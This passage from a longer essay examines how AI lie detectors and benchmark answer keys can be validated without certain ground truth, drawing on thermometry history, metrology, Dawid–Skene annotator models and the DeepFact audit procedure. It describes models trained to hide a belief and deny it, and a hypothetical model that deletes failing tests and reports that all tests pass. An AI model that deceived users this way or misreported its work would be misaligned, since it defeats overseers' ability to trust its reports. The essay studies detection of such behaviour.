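- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
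- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

A probe that scores well on one set of true and false sentences shows only that the first condition holds for those sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work that existing probes failed to generalise even to simple negations.

These conditions leave open whose beliefs a probe should find when a model plays a character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle this by definition. A model's default belief is the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which they check by asking each question five times. A model lies if it contradicts that answer, even when it is playing a character who sincerely thinks the earth is flat. This makes the labels far more certain, but many of the lies involve no wish to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues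 accept this because the false answer can mislead a user either way.

The study collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an assistant and others as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both kinds of answer followed the same character's prompt. The probes had often learned to recognise something that usually accompanies truth, such as obedience to the prompt. One test separated the two by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that "(13)" was true but disobedient and "[11]" was false but obedient. Other tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or gave a character a private false belief. Every existing probe it tested failed at least one of these tests.

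A new probe passed all of them. Von Klinski and colleagues had trained it on elementary facts, including answers that broke an instruction. This is fairly good evidence that a probe can find something that stays the same across the model's roles. That something may not be the model's belief, though, because they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, what the model believes is also true and generally accepted. Questions on which a model is consistently mistaken would help to separate belief from truth and general acceptance.

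### Easier labels

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways to get examples without judging a model's intentions directly. One is to label known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes, whatever its aim. This removes some of the doubt, but the label then covers many cases that are not deception. In an early version of one dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The answer was probably a known falsehood, but a model that wanted to deceive the user would be very unlikely to admit it.

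According to Smith and colleagues, a detector of statements that a model believes to be false would also catch all strategic deception. That seems too strong, because true statements can also mislead. A model that deleted the two failing tests could truthfully report that all the remaining ones passed. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model further questions and running the detector on its answers. This would help, since a model asked whether it had deleted anything would have to admit it, evade the question or say something false. But researchers would still need to know what the model believed, so reflexes, roles and changed beliefs would still cause the same problems.

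Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is about as certain as such labels get. An "honest" label based on the absence of such a plan is much less certain, because written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer. A detector that only recognises writing about deception could also score as well on a dataset labelled this way as one that recognises deception itself. Smith and colleagues thought the method was sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, but doubted that it would work for more capable models.

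Researchers can also train a model to have a known trait. They might write many documents that present a false claim as true and train the model on them, hoping it comes to believe the claim. But training may change only what the model says. To find out whether it believes the claim, they need the same methods they would use on any other model. If they have also trained it to hide the belief, asking it will not help.

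Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models, some with a hidden belief that the user was a woman. When a user asked one of these to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it chose feminine endings and cited the user's gender in its written reasoning. When the user asked directly what gender they were, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

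This label is unusually well supported because the model's choice of French endings contradicts its denial. It is still open to doubt. The researchers generated the training examples by giving a model written instructions for the hidden behaviour, so the trained model may have learned to play a character with a secret. Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity, much like the experimenters' regress. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have a way to detect the lie, so their examples include only lies they can detect in at least some setting.

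Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of answers had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. The researchers conclude that detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but cannot justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

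The drop in scores is a reason to doubt that a detector trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test whether it will without some labelled cases of strategic deception, though they do not claim that it will fail.

Cases from ordinary use are more relevant than any of these, particularly when a model acts as an agent and its actions can contradict what it says. They are often harder to label because the model's behaviour has more possible explanations. An evaluator could avoid some of this difficulty by labelling only the behaviour, for example "deleted failing tests and reported that all tests passed". She could check this label against the log, and most users would want to know about such behaviour whatever the model intended. But a detector that did well on these cases might still miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

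Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes pays, and one of them gets the detector. If the detector works, that model should win more than half the games. The evaluator would have to rule out simpler explanations for a higher win rate. In Werewolf, for instance, one side has much more reason to lie, so a detector might just learn to recognise which players are on that side.

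### Injecting a concept

Researchers can be surer of a model's internal state if they create it themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with single concepts, in work that Anthropic first released in 2025. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the vector v to the activations h in one layer while the model answered a different question:

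h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and give a coherent answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, the released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

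The label "Lindsey added this vector" is nearly certain because it records what the experimenter did, but it doesn't establish that the model is thinking about bread. Lindsey warns that a vector may carry meanings other than the intended one, and that injection puts a model in a situation that would never arise in normal use. He could not verify the rest of the models' descriptions of their experiences, and suspects that the models made up some details.

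In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model more often claimed that it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason. A model's own account of its intentions is therefore a poor source of labels unless researchers can check it another way.

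Several groups have since repeated the main experiment with open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the effect in Qwen-32B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two larger models on 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of the injections at the best layer, but it correctly named the concept in at most 14% of them at any layer. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it. Even that ability is unreliable, since Qwen also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands under one of the more effective injections.

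*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly found that noticing an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B. It also found that the model's denials are weak evidence that nothing was injected. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, the share of injections the model noticed rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%.

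Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models recognise injections as injections. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one in these trials too. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, an altered internal state and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may therefore have noticed only that something was odd.

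An even simpler explanation is that an injection shifts the model's answers towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that this could fully explain the apparent successes in its own yes-or-no tests. But a tendency to say "yes" would not help a model pick out which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, and in the same study a small Llama model did this far more often than chance, at least when they injected the vector in an early layer.

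Injection does have one advantage over labels that researchers derive from a model's ordinary activations, because an injected concept appears nowhere in the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured whether, inside a model, its knowledge that the capital of France is Paris was stronger than a prompt's claim that it is Rome. They then tested whether the model could predict this measure of its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well from just two of the words, such as "France" and "Rome". For one measure on Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The measure may still reflect belief, since a model may hold beliefs about familiar places more firmly. But predicting it does not require access to the model's internal state.

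The concepts in these experiments are mostly single words, and a word such as "bread" is neither true nor false. To create a lie with a known label, researchers would have to make a model believe a whole statement and give it a reason to convince someone else of the opposite. Lindsey leaves open whether injection could work with statements or preferences.

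## How can a standard be improved when no part of it is certain?

Researchers who want to test a lie detector need examples of lies, but to be sure the examples are lies, they already need some way to detect lying. The people who built early thermometers had a similar problem, because they needed known temperatures to test a thermometer and could only know those temperatures by using a tested thermometer. They never found a starting point they could be certain of, but they still ended up with good thermometers.

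### The thermometer's circle

The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general terms. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. She needs a law X = f(Y) to infer X from Y, but to test the law she would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which she doesn't have.

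The problem mattered in practice because liquids expand differently. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, looked for the right thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for instance, should give a mixture at 50. Where his calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury seemed best. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton later argued that the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they must be cooler. Settling the disagreement required measuring how much heat water absorbs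 at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer.

The mark at 100 was also uncertain. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, reports that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to resolve the discrepancy. Air pressure explained part of the variation, but the way the water boiled also seemed to matter. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

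Scientists got a steadier mark for the boiling point by putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, at a standard pressure. They also learned not to purify the water too thoroughly, because dissolved air and dust help it boil normally.

De Luc's thermometer presumably got its scale from ordinary boiling water, so he used a doubtful standard to find a fault in that same standard. He could do this because the water was 12 degrees too hot, and an error of a few degrees in his thermometer could not have accounted for that. Chang compares such cases to scratched glasses, which can still be good enough for seeing the scratches.

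### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, instead of asking which thermometer was correct. This test assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers give different readings in the same place, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true theory of heat.

Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another 360.5. Two air thermometers that he filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, so he decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

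His air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which he needed to correct for the air in some thin connecting tubes. This does little harm to the argument, because the tubes held so little air that an error in the correction hardly affected the result, and any effect could still have shown up as a disagreement.

Agreement between instruments of one type does not show that they are right, since a hundred identical clocks can all run slow by the same amount. At 320 °C, a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. If the thermometers within each type had agreed perfectly but the two types had still disagreed, Regnault's test could not have chosen between them. The test is good for eliminating bad standards, and fortunately air was the only serious candidate left.

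### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn from it to improve the standard. Sometimes they only make it more precise, as when numbered thermometers replaced instruments that showed only whether things were getting warmer. At other times they correct it. People first trusted such instruments because they roughly matched what the skin feels, but later trusted them over the skin, for instance when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one.

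An example in the NYU notes shows how the steps can converge. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, he had to start with the vessel at the mixture's temperature, which he did not yet know. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

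Suppose the mixture would settle at 60 degrees by itself and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result, so

measured temperature = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × starting temperature of the vessel.

If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the mixture comes out at 59. If the vessel starts at 59, the mixture comes out at 59.9. Starting at 59.9 gives 59.99, so each round gets closer to the answer without anyone having to know it in advance.

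Now suppose the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high. The vessel still ends up at the same temperature as the mixture, because the same thermometer measured both. The readings settle just as quickly, but at 62 degrees. Repeating the experiment removes the error due to the vessel but leaves the thermometer's error unchanged.

Chang accepts that nobody can measure progress by closeness to the truth, because that would require already knowing the truth. He measures it by features that scientists can recognise, such as consistency, scope and the ability to predict new things. This seems right as an account of how scientists make decisions, but it means that a standard can improve by his criteria at every step and still contain an error like the extra 2 degrees.

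### Stated uncertainty instead of true values

Metrologists, who study measurement and maintain its standards, have the same difficulty with every instrument. Accuracy can be defined as closeness to the true value, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the exact true values of most scientific quantities are commonly thought to be unknowable. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) also allows a definition based on the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing being measured, given the evidence. The narrower the range, the more accurate the measurement, so a measurement is more accurate if the evidence leaves a range of 19.9 to 20.1 grams than if it leaves 19 to 21.

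On this approach, the number on a display is only an indication, meaning a state of the instrument. The measurement result is a claim about the object, such as "the mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%". The two differ as "the log reads PASS" differs from "the program passed these tests". According to Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, calibration procedures establish a reliable relation between an instrument's indications and features of the objects being measured.

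For the cook with the untested kitchen scale, calibration means putting a known weight on it. She has reason to trust the weight if its maker compared it with a better one, and somebody compared that one with a better one still, in a chain that leads back to a national standard. Metrologists call this traceability. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. If the weight is uncertain by 1 gram and the scale's readings scatter by 3 grams, and the two errors are independent, the usual rule gives a combined uncertainty of

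√(1² + 3²) = 3.2 grams.

If both errors had the same cause and always went in the same direction, they would simply add up to 4 grams.

Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. This definition is true by stipulation, like that of the metre, but laboratories still have to build equipment to put it into practice. Doing so takes a great deal of theory, and each laboratory's result has its own uncertainty, so the chain does not end in an object whose mass is beyond doubt.

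Remote sensing, the field that gave evaluators the term "ground truth", has moved towards this practice. According to the University of Reading's *Determining the Measurement Function*, in 2010 an international committee of space agencies endorsed the principle that every measured value should come with information about its uncertainty, though the agencies are still adopting it. Similarly, evaluators of AI systems who know only roughly how many labels are wrong could report a range for a model's accuracy instead of a single corrected score.

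Metrologists also count vagueness in the definition of a quantity as a source of uncertainty. "Skill at repairing software" is much vaguer than "mass", so a benchmark score would still be somewhat uncertain even if every label were right.

Stating the uncertainty of measurements does not rule out shared errors, because all the measurements being compared may be off in the same direction. Metrologists respond by comparing instruments that work in different ways and correcting for every disturbance they can model. These methods protect against disturbances they have thought of, but may miss others.

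### Accuracy without an answer key

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how often annotators are wrong without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, where several people may record different answers for one patient and nobody knows which is true.

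A simple case shows why this is possible. Three annotators label the same yes/no items. Assume that each is right with the same probability a, that they are as likely to get a "yes" wrong as a "no", and that their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)².

If each pair agrees on 82% of the items, the left-hand side is 0.64, which is 0.8². So 2a − 1 = 0.8, and each annotator is right 90% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 97% of the time.

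The equation has a second solution, because −0.8 squared is also 0.64. Annotators who were right only 10% of the time would agree just as often. The evaluator therefore has to assume they do better than chance, which she can't check from the labels alone.

Three annotators are enough even if their accuracies differ. Suppose A and B agree on 86% of the items, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For annotator A,

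(2a − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81,

so A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 80% for C.

Dawid and Skene's method also handles more than two possible answers and annotators who make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. It starts from a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the annotators who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, a form of epistemic iteration that a computer can carry out in seconds.

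Now suppose that all three annotators learned from the same faulty guide. The guide gives the wrong answer for 200 of 1,000 items, perhaps because it calls every reddish animal with a bushy tail a fox. Each annotator follows the guide 90% of the time and slips at random on the other 10%. Two annotators agree when both follow the guide or both slip, which is still 82% of the time. The formula still gives 90%, but this is now how often they follow the guide. They are right when they follow it on a good item or slip on a bad one:

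0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

So each annotator is right 74% of the time, and the majority only 78%. The labels would show the same patterns if the annotators were 90% accurate, so no analysis of the labels alone could reveal the difference. Adding another hundred annotators with the same guide would only show more precisely which labels the guide leads to.

### Do language models share mistakes?

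Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors may well have a common source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

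Asking several of the best models to help improve an answer key helps less than one might hope, even if they come from different companies, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong.

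These studies count an answer as wrong when it differs from the key, so if the key is wrong, models that appear to share a mistake may all be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, lists flawed questions among the possible reasons for shared errors, along with common misconceptions and similar training. A question is therefore worth rechecking when strong models unanimously reject its label, but their agreement does not show whether the label or the models are wrong.

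### Audit, then score

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build this rechecking into a benchmark. The benchmark tests programs that fact-check long research reports written by AI systems. The programs have to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supports a given sentence, which can take an expert hours.

They call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. Experts write the first version of the answer key, and each label gets a written reason.
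2. A fact-checking program, the challenger, gives its own verdicts. Where it disagrees with the key, it has to submit evidence and an argument.
3. An auditor compares the argument with the reason in the key, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The challenger is scored against the revised key.

To find out whether the key was improving, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence. The experts, PhD students checking reports in their own fields, were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims when working alone. They then audited three programs in turn, each stronger than the last, and their accuracy rose to 80.4% in the first round and 90.9% by the third.

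The experts' starting score of 60.8% mainly shows that they missed many planted errors, since calling all 143 claims unsupported would have scored 84%. It doesn't mean that they would get 39% of ordinary claims wrong. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with experts who took a second look without seeing a program's argument, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra time.

The first audit round is the most revealing. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

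| Expert alone | Program | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 32 of the program's 40 good corrections and resisted 19 of its 23 bad ones, so they were not just deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both the program and the key had got wrong, as one would expect, because there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Huang and colleagues could count these shared errors only because they had planted the answers. Stronger programs later exposed some of them, and about 13 of the 143 labels were still wrong at the end.

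### When a model helps to correct its own exam

The method could therefore converge on whatever answers the experts and the programs share. This danger is greatest when the model that proposes corrections is also being graded. Suppose a key has 1,000 yes/no labels, and a model's answers differ from 100 of them. The auditors judge every dispute correctly and find the model right in 60.

| | Items | Original key | Model | Revised key |
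|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed, model right | 60 | wrong | right | right |
| Disputed, key right | 40 | right | wrong | right |
| Undisputed, both right | 810 | right | right | right |
| Undisputed, both wrong | 90 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The audit has raised the key from 85% to 91% correct. But it has also raised the model's score from 90% to 96%, further above its true accuracy of 87%. So a revision can make every changed label right and still make the score less accurate. A perfect model would score only 91% on the revised key, below the model that helped to revise it.

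Huang and colleagues' results are open to this objection. Their program, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. DeepFact-Eval had been the challenger in two of the three rounds, while that rival had never been the challenger. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, particularly since experts made the final decisions. Scores on labels that no program had challenged would not settle the question, because shared errors survive in those labels. A fairer comparison would use new claims labeled by experts who had seen no program's verdict.

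Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets and rechecked only the items where it disagreed with the labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the evidence in the dataset did not support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for the program's answer with the reasons for the label, without knowing which were which. They could not decide 7 cases and preferred the program's answer in 4 of the remaining 10. From this, Huang and colleagues estimate that the program's accuracy was 94.7%, rather than the 84.6% measured against the original labels. The label errors seem real, but rechecking only a program's apparent mistakes can never lower its score.

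Such a procedure can miss many errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that AI judges missed almost all the label errors a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. Correcting the labels with the judges' answers changed the best model's score by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the labels were accurate.

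Huang and colleagues know that repeated updates could tune a benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They plan to rely mainly on AI auditors in future, to keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims, and to have experts recheck the key whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims are a safeguard, but mostly against the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the auditors and challengers agree on a mistake, they make no update, so the mistake doesn't count toward the 5% that triggers a recheck.

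### What counts as an independent check

A check is independent only of particular sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when they get hotter. The experiment seems circular because the thermometer works only if mercury expands, but scientists can first check the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume. The gas thermometer relies on its own assumptions, but it doesn't assume that mercury expands.

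In another example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of two metals, and they all gave about −40 °C. None of these instruments was beyond doubt, but they had little in common that could have made them all wrong by the same amount.

By this standard, many checks on answer keys are weaker than they look. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), a language model reviewed each label five times and flagged it if at least four reviews found a serious error. Repeating the review filters out random errors, but not errors the model makes every time. Physicians then examined selected cases alongside the model's written criticism. They could reject a bad criticism, but may have been less likely to notice a problem it didn't mention. *Follow the Policy,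 Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found errors shared by the procedure that generated the reference answers and the replay meant to check them.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what a given character would decide, used a better design. Three experts who had not helped to build it answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the key's answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert, who knew the key's answers, then approved all 19. The first three experts could not have copied the key, but they may still have shared the assumptions of the people who wrote it about how characters behave.

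The check also has to cover labels that nobody disputes. In the example with 1,000 labels, an evaluator could draw 100 of the 900 undisputed items at random and have people relabel them without seeing the key or the model's answer. If their method did not share the original mistake, she would expect to find about 10 errors, and would learn that the 96% score was much too high.

Planted cases are useful for the same reason. Huang and colleagues knew a sentence was false because they had made it false, much as Chadwick knew that no particles could reach the screen. They could also be wrong, but their errors would not come from misreading the literature that the experts and the programs had read.

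### Repair or replace?

The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics thought his scale gave temperatures far too high when converted to Fahrenheit. They preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

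That was a good reason to distrust the clay, because the other methods depended on different physical processes, but it was not yet a reason to discard it. If clay had always shrunk in the same way, scientists could have kept the pieces and corrected the conversion. A standard cannot be corrected when its errors follow no discernible pattern, or when the information needed to correct them is gone. The mushroom dataset has the second problem, because it doesn't show which of the mushrooms labelled "poisonous" were merely doubtful.

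Correcting a benchmark's labels does not always help. Epoch AI could repair FrontierMath, but better tests for SWE-bench Verified would not solve the problem that a model's training data had included the bug fixes, so OpenAI had good reason to recommend a different benchmark.

A standard may also fail in only part of its range. Regnault stopped using mercury thermometers at high temperatures, but they agreed well enough with air thermometers between 0 and 100 °C. Similarly, a benchmark with 5% wrong labels may be useless for comparing two models that are both right 98% of the time, but good enough to show that one model is right twice as often as another.

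If two standards disagree because they measure different things, correcting one to match the other would destroy information. Some philosophers of science argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects for a single scale and need several measures. Skill at repairing software may also need several, so an evaluator might do best to report both the test results and the maintainers' verdicts.

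Replacing or revising a standard makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Huang and colleagues therefore want every score reported with the version of the answer key used to compute it. Evaluators can compare models over several years by keeping the models' original answers and rescoring them all with the same version.
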